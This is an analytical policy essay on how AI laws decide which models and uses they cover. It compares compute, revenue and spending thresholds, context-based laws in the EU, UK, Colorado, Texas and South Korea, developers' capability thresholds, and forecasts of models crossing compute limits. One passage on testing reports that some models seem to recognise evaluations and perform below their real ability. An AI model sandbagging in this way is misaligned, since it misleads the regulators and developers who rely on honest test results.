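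Revenue is also easier to calculate than research spending. Gross revenue includes all of a company's sales, whether or not they involve AI, and a company with enough sales counts as large even if it makes a loss. A company that uses the same engineers and chips to improve its search engine and to train general-purpose models would have to decide how much of their cost to include in its research spending. Counting only compute would be simpler, but the company would still have to divide the cost of shared chips. Regulators would also have to watch for companies that divided their research budgets among subsidiaries.

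The three states use compute to identify the companies at the frontier, while Ball and Ramakrishnan would use research spending. The states use revenue only to separate those companies by their financial resources. A state could adopt Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal by replacing its compute threshold with a research-spending threshold and still keep the $500 million revenue tier for the most expensive duties.

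## The case for triggers based on deployment context

A model's training compute stays the same whether a customer uses the model to search an archive or to help treat patients, but the possible harm depends on the use. If a language model makes a mistake while searching historical documents, a researcher might lose an afternoon. A similar model summarising a hospital patient's notes might leave out an allergy.

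*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the language model developer Cohere, compares judging a model's risk by its training compute to judging the risk of electricity by its wattage. The danger of electricity depends on whether it powers a refrigerator or is exposed in a dangling live wire, and on safety features such as circuit breakers.

A trigger based on use would cover the hospital's tool but not the archive's, whatever the size of the model. It can also put duties on the organisation best placed to prevent harm. The hospital decides whether a doctor checks each summary against the original notes, while the developer may not know that the hospital is using its model.

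Cohere has a commercial interest in this view, because duties based on use fall partly on its customers. But it asks governments to assess deployment context and other factors alongside compute, not instead of it.

### What a model cannot know

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

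Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and that she must open an attachment. The only malicious part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, including ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences where the attack arrives, in email scanners and website blocklists, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

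They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. In early 2024, they thought that information on pathogens was already easy to find and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary biology. A model would have to refuse all bioengineering work to guarantee that it never helped an attacker.

Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images. They also accept that developers can reasonably block all nude images, even though a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented, because users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write emails. This weakens their general claim. If a blanket refusal is sometimes justified, a developer might also decide to block a narrow class of biology questions,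 and inconvenience some legitimate researchers, to make a rare catastrophe less likely. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

The essay also supports existing context laws less directly than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies "less strongly" to bias and accidents, the harms that most context laws address. A criminal who sends phishing emails will not comply with a law on high-risk uses, so the phishing example is a better argument for rules on email providers and others who can block an attack. The justification for laws on hiring and lending is simpler, since employers and banks are lawful businesses that a regulator can find and compel to change.

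Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), gives more attention to accidents. One of its examples is a sepsis prediction program made by the hospital software company Epic. The program looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that organisations will adopt it most slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences. They therefore want governments to make society better at absorbing harm instead of restricting who can build powerful models. This advice depends partly on the forecast. If AI spreads much faster than they expect, regulators will have less time to learn about each use and write rules for it.

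### The UK's reliance on existing regulators

In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government adopted a policy of regulating the uses of AI. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, financial services and data protection, would apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles would have no statutory force at first. The white paper did not propose a new AI regulator or a list of high-risk systems.

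The white paper did not assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. A system that detects superficial scratches on machinery may pose little risk even when it is used in critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothes shop needs less regulation than a similar one that helps diagnose patients.

Leaving AI to existing sector regulators is the purest form of a context trigger, because the regulator judges each application by its likely results. A medicines regulator, for example, already knows how hospitals work and can use its existing powers. The weakness is that some uses have no single regulator. In Britain, the data protection and equality authorities each deal with part of hiring.

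General-purpose models pose the same problem on a larger scale because one model can be used in every regulator's field at once. In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government acknowledged this and made a case for future binding duties on the few companies that develop the most capable models.

### How the EU defines a high-risk use

The AI Act puts more of the judgement into the statute. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A separate rule covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law.

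The annex lists particular uses within each of its eight areas, and a system is covered only if it is intended for one of them. Under employment, the annex lists systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. A payroll program that multiplies hours by wages also relates to employment but is not on the list.

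Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the provider must intend the system for at least one of these tasks:

- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
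- preparing for an assessment that is relevant to a listed use

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, that is, one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate, for example, their work performance, health or reliability. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

### A tool that ranks CVs

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that scores job applicants' CVs out of 100. A logistics company receives 400 applications for a manager's job, and its recruiter reads only the 20 with the highest scores.

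The tool evaluates candidates, so it is on the Annex III list. It also materially influences the outcome, because 380 people lose their chance before anyone reads their CVs. The software firm therefore could not avoid the high-risk category by arguing that the tool merely prepares for the recruiter's decision. That argument would fail in any case, because scoring people on how well they are likely to do a job is profiling. The firm could work out that the tool is high-risk without knowing how much compute went into the model.

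A different tool that only converted CVs into a standard layout would probably qualify for the exemption as a narrow procedural task.

Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the main duties for the ranking tool divide as follows.

| Stage | Software firm (provider) | Logistics company (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, examine training data for errors and bias, test accuracy and security, document the design, write instructions, assess compliance and register the tool | Assign competent, trained people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that the company uses it |
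| During use | Monitor how the tool performs, correct faults and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, check that the data it supplies are suitable, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and warn the software firm of risks |
| After a rejection | – | Explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision if the applicant asks |

The division reflects what each company can control. Only the software firm can examine the training data, and only the logistics company can make sure its recruiter does not follow the ranking blindly. The Act lets providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance without an outside body.

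The division works less well if the recruiter pastes the 400 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The logistics company could then have to examine training data it has never seen. This rule stops employers from avoiding the law by using a general tool, but it gives them duties they may be unable to perform.

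### Colorado's test of consequential decisions

*Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, used a general test instead of a list of systems. An AI system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident received education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome.

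Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A deployer would also have needed a risk-management programme and an impact assessment of each system at least once a year. It would have had to notify people before a decision and, if the decision went against them, give its reasons and let them correct wrong data and appeal.

These duties never took effect. The act set a start date of February 1, 2026, which legislators later moved to June 30. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice challenged the law in federal court (Illinois Lawyer Now, *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists*, 2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court issued a temporary order on April 27 blocking enforcement.

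On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the Colorado AI Act. The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned at the time that xAI's pending suit could delay it.

The new act keeps the idea of a consequential decision but drops legal services from the list. It also requires the software's output to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and to actually affect the outcome, whereas under the 2024 act it was enough that the output could alter the outcome. The new definition lists ranking and scoring as ways of affecting a decision, so the CV tool would be covered if the logistics company used it in Colorado as described.

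Colorado's trigger depends on how the deployer uses a tool, while the EU's depends mainly on the purpose the provider intended. If the recruiter bought the tool but read all 400 CVs and ignored the scores, the tool would still be high-risk in the EU. In Colorado, the company would owe the applicants nothing under this act, because the scores had not influenced the decision. Colorado's test follows the risk to applicants more closely, but to apply it, an outsider would have to know what the recruiter did with the scores.

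The duties in Colorado are also much lighter. The software firm must tell the logistics company what the tool is for, what categories of data trained it, what its known limitations are and how to use it. The logistics company must notify applicants that it uses the tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe to them the decision and the tool's part in it. The rejected applicant can ask to correct factual errors and can request a review by a person with authority to reverse the decision. The company has to offer this review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable".

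Neither company has to test the tool for bias. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination among the obligations that legislators removed. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new act holds the developer and deployer each responsible for their share of the fault. A rejected applicant may learn that a tool scored her badly, but the act does little to ensure beforehand that the score is fair.

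Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new act. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but if the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the company will usually get 60 days to correct it first.

### The objection that context laws spread too widely

A law triggered by use can reach far more organisations than a law for frontier developers, because almost every business hires people and many use software to do it. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this objection with Texas's House Bill 1709 (HB 1709), which legislators considered until mid-March 2025. By their account, the bill would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk-management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to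 services or opportunities, or the terms on which they received them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithms determine who sees the advertisement, and so who has a chance to apply. The bill defined a decision to include the smaller choices that lead to a final one, so they think the business would plausibly have needed a plan and an assessment just to post the advertisement. They add that an employer might have needed both to draft a job description with a language model. A court could have rejected these readings as absurd, but employers would have had to rely on a court doing so.

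The example has a flaw. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's own summary of HB 1709, the bill's duties for users applied only to corporations that the federal Small Business Administration does not class as small. If the summary is right, the small business would have been exempt, but a large employer posting the same advertisement would not. The bill did not become law, and its sponsor replaced it with HB 149, which Texas enacted in June 2025. HB 149 prohibits certain intentional harms instead of requiring assessments for high-risk uses.

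Defenders of context triggers can reply that this is a drafting problem that narrower definitions and explicit exceptions would solve. Colorado's two acts show that the quality of the exceptions matters a lot.

The 2024 act had a long list of exempt technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers. Most of these exemptions added almost nothing, because they applied only if the technology was not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and such technology was already outside the definition of high-risk. The act also did not mention advertising, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading would have been arguable in Colorado too. Their example of a job description is weaker, because a job description is not about any particular applicant. In either case, a small business could have avoided the paperwork, because the act excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from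 the risk programme and the impact assessment, on certain conditions.

The 2026 act deals with both examples much more clearly. It excludes advertising, search and content moderation from the definition of a consequential decision. It also excludes tools used solely to draft, translate or organise material for human review in administrative work, which would probably cover the job description. On this evidence, the reply succeeds against the specific cases Ball and Ramakrishnan raise.

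But an exception can also exclude a harm that the law was meant to prevent. If a platform showed an advertisement for engineers almost entirely to men, women would lose the chance to apply. Colorado's new act would not cover that use of AI, although discrimination law might. The EU chose to cover it by including targeted job advertisements in Annex III. Legislators can decide how widely a context-based law applies, but narrowing it gives up some protection.

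Better definitions also leave part of the objection unanswered. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that heavy paperwork makes companies leave decisions about AI to senior managers, even though new general-purpose technologies tend to bring the largest benefits when many people experiment with them. They doubt that legislators can foresee the important uses of a technology that may create new kinds of work. They also point out that some dangers arise during training, before there is any use to regulate.

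The EU can partly make up for uses that lawmakers didn't foresee, because the Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new statute, though only within the eight existing areas. Colorado's broader test needs fewer updates, since it covers a new kind of hiring software as soon as the software influences who gets a job. Covering a new use outside hiring and the other listed fields would still require legislation.

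Colorado reduced the burden mainly by making the duties lighter. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the new act still applies broadly to AI in consequential decisions. The act also accepts some compliance with other laws in place of its own requirements. For example, a lender that already sends a rejected borrower the notice required by federal credit law need not send a second one if the first contains the necessary information.

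The act has no exemption for small employers, so a ten-person firm that ranks applicants with software will have to notify them and explain its rejections. The work is modest for each firm, but many firms that have never trained a model will have to do it.

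## The case for combining triggers

A legislature needs more than one measure if it is worried about both small programs that reject loan applicants, which a law based only on training compute would miss, and powerful models that their developers have not yet released, which a law based only on use would miss. Bommasani and colleagues take this view, quoting other researchers' judgement that a "single threshold metric is inadequate".

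Bommasani and colleagues would start from the purpose of each rule. If lawmakers fear that one model's failure could disrupt thousands of businesses at once, they should consider how many businesses use that model. Training compute is a poor substitute because it does not measure how widely a developer has distributed a model. If lawmakers use compute at all, Bommasani and colleagues would make it an easy first screen, followed by other measures.

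They also want lawmakers to keep the power to change the measure as well as the number. Raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations would keep a law focused on the largest training runs. It would not help if developers started to get most of their gains from extra computation while a model answers questions, which training compute doesn't include. A regulator with the power to change the measure could add test results or user numbers.

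An agency's power to update the rules worries companies, which fear sudden changes, and legislators, who fear that the agency will stretch the law. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments on an early version of the group's report, suggests regularly scheduled reviews and a clause stating the law's purpose. The clause could, for example, confine future updates to the most advanced models.

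### South Korea's parallel triggers

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on January 22, 2026. The Act attaches separate duties to several triggers, and a company can meet more than one. The table is based on *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim.

| Trigger | What meets it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Use in a listed area, with a possible significant effect on life, safety or basic rights | Tell users, manage risks, plan how to explain results, provide human oversight and keep records for five years |
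| Large-scale AI | At least 10^26 operations in training, cutting-edge technology, and a likely widespread and significant effect on basic rights | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and send the results to the science ministry |
| Generative AI | A product or service that generates content such as images and video | Tell users and label the output |
| Size of a foreign company with no Korean office | Yearly revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or more than a million daily Korean users | Appoint a representative in Korea |

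The listed areas include energy, health care, transport, hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren. A small program that decides on loans by itself could be high-impact however little compute went into it. The developer of a very large model could have the large-scale duties even if it sold nothing to banks. If it also offered the model for loan decisions, it would have to meet two sets of requirements, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

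Adding another trigger to the table widens the law, because meeting any one of them creates duties. The conditions for large-scale AI narrow it, because a model must meet all three. A developer can calculate whether its model will reach 10^26 operations, but somebody has to judge whether the model's effect on basic rights will be widespread. The extra conditions can exempt a large model that poses little risk, but they also remove some of the certainty that makes compute attractive as a trigger.

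The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that officials chose the 10^26 threshold in view of foreign rules, including the American figure, and advances in the technology. Because the threshold is in a decree, the government can change it without a new statute.

So far the two main triggers have covered very little. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect, the government believed no model anywhere met the large-scale conditions. It also thought no Korean service was high-impact, because it reserved that category for fully automated systems such as the most advanced self-driving cars. But the broadcaster SBS, in *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*, reported an official estimate that the act reached about 1,800 of the country's roughly 2,500 AI companies. Most of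 them presumably had duties only under the rules for generative AI.

The government's reading of "high-impact" would exclude a tool that ranks job applicants if a recruiter makes the final choice. In 정 (2026), *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo warns companies not to rely on that exclusion. If the recruiter simply adopts the ranking, he argues, the recruiter's signature will hardly show that the tool's influence was minor. His reading fits the purpose of the law better, but it would cover many more employers.

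Companies have had little reason to test the question. The ministry has promised at least a year without fines or investigations, except after serious harm such as a death, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

### Official judgement under the EU's Annex XIII

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission can consider when it decides whether a model below the threshold belongs in the same class. By Bommasani and colleagues' account, the criteria include:

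- the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset
- the estimated cost, duration and energy use of training
- results on tests of the model's capabilities
- its reach in the EU market, as shown by at least 10,000 registered business users or by the number of registered end users

A scientific panel can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that the numerical thresholds have missed.

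Suppose a company trains a compact model, partly on text generated by a larger model, using 4 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. But if the compact model matches the most advanced models on tests and 12,000 businesses use it, the Commission has good grounds to designate it. SB 53 gives Californian officials no comparable power.

However, some of this evidence arrives late. Nobody can count a model's business users until its developer has released it, and the panel can raise an alert only if it has some information about the model. When the company in the example planned its training run, it also could not be sure whether the heavier duties would apply.

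### Compute first, then a capability test

A law can also apply its triggers in sequence, using an easy measurement to decide which models need a harder one. Arnold and Bernardo recommend following a compute threshold with a capability threshold, because test results are closer to the actual risk and less likely to become outdated.

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a finished model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. Once a model can do it, the developer must add safeguards. SB 53 comes close to the two-step design. Compute and revenue determine which developers must publish a safety framework, and each developer's own capability thresholds then determine when it must do more.

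Those thresholds differ from company to company. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use. (This is Matthew Ball, not the Ball who proposed a spending threshold with Ramakrishnan.)

OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks depends on what the model can do, for example whether it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for example if few criminals had access to it. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026, so it had no threshold to compare.

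The companies' wording on biological weapons is more similar. At its lower level, each of the three asks whether a model would help people with limited training or resources. But Anthropic has said its wording makes it "hard to be confident" whether a model has crossed the threshold. Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot check their conclusions.

Two models released in April 2026 show how much the wording can matter. Evaluators had each model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High and introduced additional safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold. A company can still restrict a model voluntarily, so the comparison shows a difference in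 formal commitments and not necessarily in caution.

### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum threshold for each danger and a shared way to measure it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

For misuse, they start from expected harm:

Expected harm per year = number of attacks × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

The harm attributable to an AI model is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals attempt one type of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If the public release of a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, of which $40 million is attributable to the model. If the developer instead restricts access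 so that misuse falls to a tenth of what public release would allow, the added harm is $4 million. Whether a model is acceptable can therefore depend on how it is released.

They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. The figure is only illustrative. They chose most of the inputs themselves and counted no benefit from defenders using AI, even though nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks, where they think defensive AI is most mature.

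The proposed cyber threshold does not depend on that estimate. Its lowest level would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Every developer would use the same testing software, a number of attempts fixed in advance, and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Higher levels would cover models that find software vulnerabilities by themselves or break into well-defended targets.

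Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the matter. But the lower end of the interval they chose, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. With one success in ten attempts, the 95% interval starts at about 0.25%. Letting a single completed attack, even a lucky one, meet the requirement may still be sensible for a dangerous ability.

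Anterola and colleagues found no workable threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that researchers have no record from which to estimate how often each stage succeeds. Some existing tests are too easy for current models, others cover only part of the process, and outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's trials with human participants. The researchers describe the evidence a threshold would need and leave setting the number for later.

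The third danger is AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other risk arrive sooner. They propose a threshold that they think fits all three companies' wording: a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months, equivalent to at least 15 months of ordinary progress in three. Benchmark scores would measure progress. Regulators would need three months of data before the threshold could take effect, and they would also have to show that the model caused the acceleration.

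No public body can yet enforce any of these thresholds. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, not for setting a weaker threshold than its competitors.

### Developers that avoid testing

A capability trigger used alone discourages developers from testing for the capabilities that would activate it, which is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending threshold. Adding an earlier threshold based on compute or developer size removes most of this incentive. The law can require every developer above that threshold to test for particular capabilities and report the results, so that failing to test is a violation.

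The order has to specify the test, or the developer can choose an easy one. Models get further in the simulated network attack when they can use more tokens. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that stopped at 10 million could honestly report a reassuring result. Some recent models also seem to recognise when they are being tested, and may then perform below their real ability. Fixed procedures and outside testers would do more to prevent easy tests than to prevent this underperformance.

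The reply also does not cover models below the first threshold. In California, a developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations has no duty to test it under SB 53. If the state added a capability trigger for smaller models without requiring tests, that developer would have a reason to avoid learning what its model can do. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would cover that model. For a model below 10^25, the scientific panel could alert the Commission, but it would need evidence from elsewhere if the developer had run no tests.

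### The cost in complexity

Each trigger needs a definition, a method of measurement and someone to keep it up to date. Two yes-or-no triggers sort companies into four groups, and the four triggers in the Korean table could produce sixteen, although some combinations will be rare. Shin & Kim give the example of a company that builds generative AI and uses it to offer loan screening. That company is both a developer and a deployer, and it provides both generative and high-impact AI.

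*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that, eight months after the Korean law took effect, its official help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the transparency duties. Companies would probably have asked many of the same questions about a law that contained only those duties, so the total overstates the burden of combining triggers.

The high-impact category has also caused problems. Companies must decide for themselves whether they belong in it, and can ask the ministry if they are unsure. Only about ten had asked by September 2026, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The ministry was already rewriting its guidelines on the category and hoped to finish in January 2027.

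One response is to remove triggers. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, urged Korea to drop the revenue and user thresholds for foreign companies. It also recommended that each ministry set measurable results for AI in its own field, replacing much of the paperwork for high-impact systems. This approach would shorten the law, but it would depend on good tests, which are still missing for some of the gravest risks.

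Legislators can also keep the triggers and reduce the overlap between duties. The ministry's draft decree treated a company as having met its high-impact duties if it had taken the same or similar measures under another law, such as the one on digital medical products. Arnold and Bernardo suggest releasing a model from some requirements if months of use show that it has not materially contributed to the relevant risk. The regulator would still have to examine the evidence for each exemption, so it would take on part of the companies' work.

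## How well compute and company size track danger

Training compute can fail as a proxy for danger because it may poorly predict a model's capabilities, or because those capabilities may poorly predict how much harm results. Researchers have studied the first relationship in some detail. The second "remains poorly understood", according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Heim, one of its four authors, also helped make the original case for compute thresholds, so the study's doubts about compute come partly from a supporter.

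### What compute predicts

Training compute is most clearly linked to loss, the measure of error that pre-training reduces. In a comparison of 231 language models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, larger training runs achieved lower loss. But compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many of the tasks people give to models, and it does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. This is a serious limitation for a safety law, which is concerned with a few particular tasks, such as breaking into a network or helping someone make a pathogen.

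Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models, reports that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Newer models have usually used more compute, so it is hard to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that both matter. Accuracy on two benchmarks rose with compute, but recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones trained with the same amount.

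Many companies do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates some of it from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, above it. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores, because they are calculated by assuming that it does.

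### Why the link has loosened

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They do better on many tasks when they use more computation to answer, and this computation doesn't count as training compute. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with only 6 among models without reasoning.

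Developers have also changed how they divide compute among the stages of training. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because the later stages used so little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one of those stages used about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but that everything after pre-training made up about 20% of total training compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They add that they probably would not have foreseen this shift a year earlier.

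Some small models now match larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini equalled the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini and OpenAI's other small reasoning models probably used less than 10^25 operations. Reaching 80% on a standard test of school mathematics once took a model with about 34 billion parameters. By 2023, a model with 1.3 billion had improved from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original training compute. Small models that do well on one such test still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects, so these results don't show that size has stopped mattering.

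Compute has also become a less reliable guide to the order of OpenAI's own flagship models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year, so a regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put the older one first. In mid-2025, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold for a "frontier model" in SB 53. But if that figure were too low by a factor of 2.2, the average error for estimates from benchmark scores, the true figure would be above the threshold. Outsiders therefore could not say with confidence whether the law's definition covered one of the best-known models of 2025.

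Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best proxy available before release, because the newer techniques seem to work only on a model that has already had substantial pre-training. Developers have also tended to put their savings from better methods into larger models instead of spending less. Compute therefore remains a fairly good guide to which companies are at the frontier, but it is a worse guide to which of two models is more capable, and worse still to whether a model has a specific dangerous ability.

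### How fast a threshold drifts

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Suppose the amount falls threefold every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take a third of that in a year, and in two years:

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Within about 25 months, a model could have the capability that the American threshold originally represented and fall below even the EU's. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

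| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

These rates are illustrative. Measuring the true rate would require training models repeatedly, with one improvement removed each time. Erben and colleagues call such experiments "prohibitively expensive" and ask whether regulators could pay for some of them. Until someone runs them, an agency that wanted to lower a threshold to match efficiency gains would have to guess by how much.

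Single comparisons can suggest much faster progress. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball's 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, cites an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. But training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. A model with one-eighteenth of the parameters, trained on six times as much text, would need a third of the compute. The parameter ratio is also an estimate, since OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's size.

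### How many models will cross the thresholds

As training runs grow, more models cross the fixed thresholds each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many will. They projected total global AI compute, estimated the share developers would use to train released models, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the projection 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median number of released models above each threshold, with the 90% interval in brackets.

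| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning published the forecast in April 2025, about 30 models were above 10^25 and two were above 10^26. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the lower threshold and could not rule out another 22. The count of 33 was already just inside the range forecast for the end of the year. Two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, though Epoch AI labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Several others, including o1 and o3, had no numerical estimate.

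A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its central projection for 2030 is more than 200. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's result for 2026, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The database also omits many lesser-known models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

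These forecasts count models, but regulators deal with companies. The 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, and eight of the models were OpenAI's. The forecasts also do not show how many models a given law will cover. For example, the EU's duties do not apply to a model that its developer offers only in China, while a company that substantially modifies someone else's model might acquire duties of its own.

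### How one threshold makes both errors

As training becomes more efficient and the largest runs grow, a fixed compute threshold misses capable models and covers ordinary ones. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the size of the largest training run at the time. If efficiency then improves threefold a year and the largest runs grow fourfold, after one year a developer could match the original model with a third of the threshold compute, while a run at the threshold would be a quarter the size of the largest.

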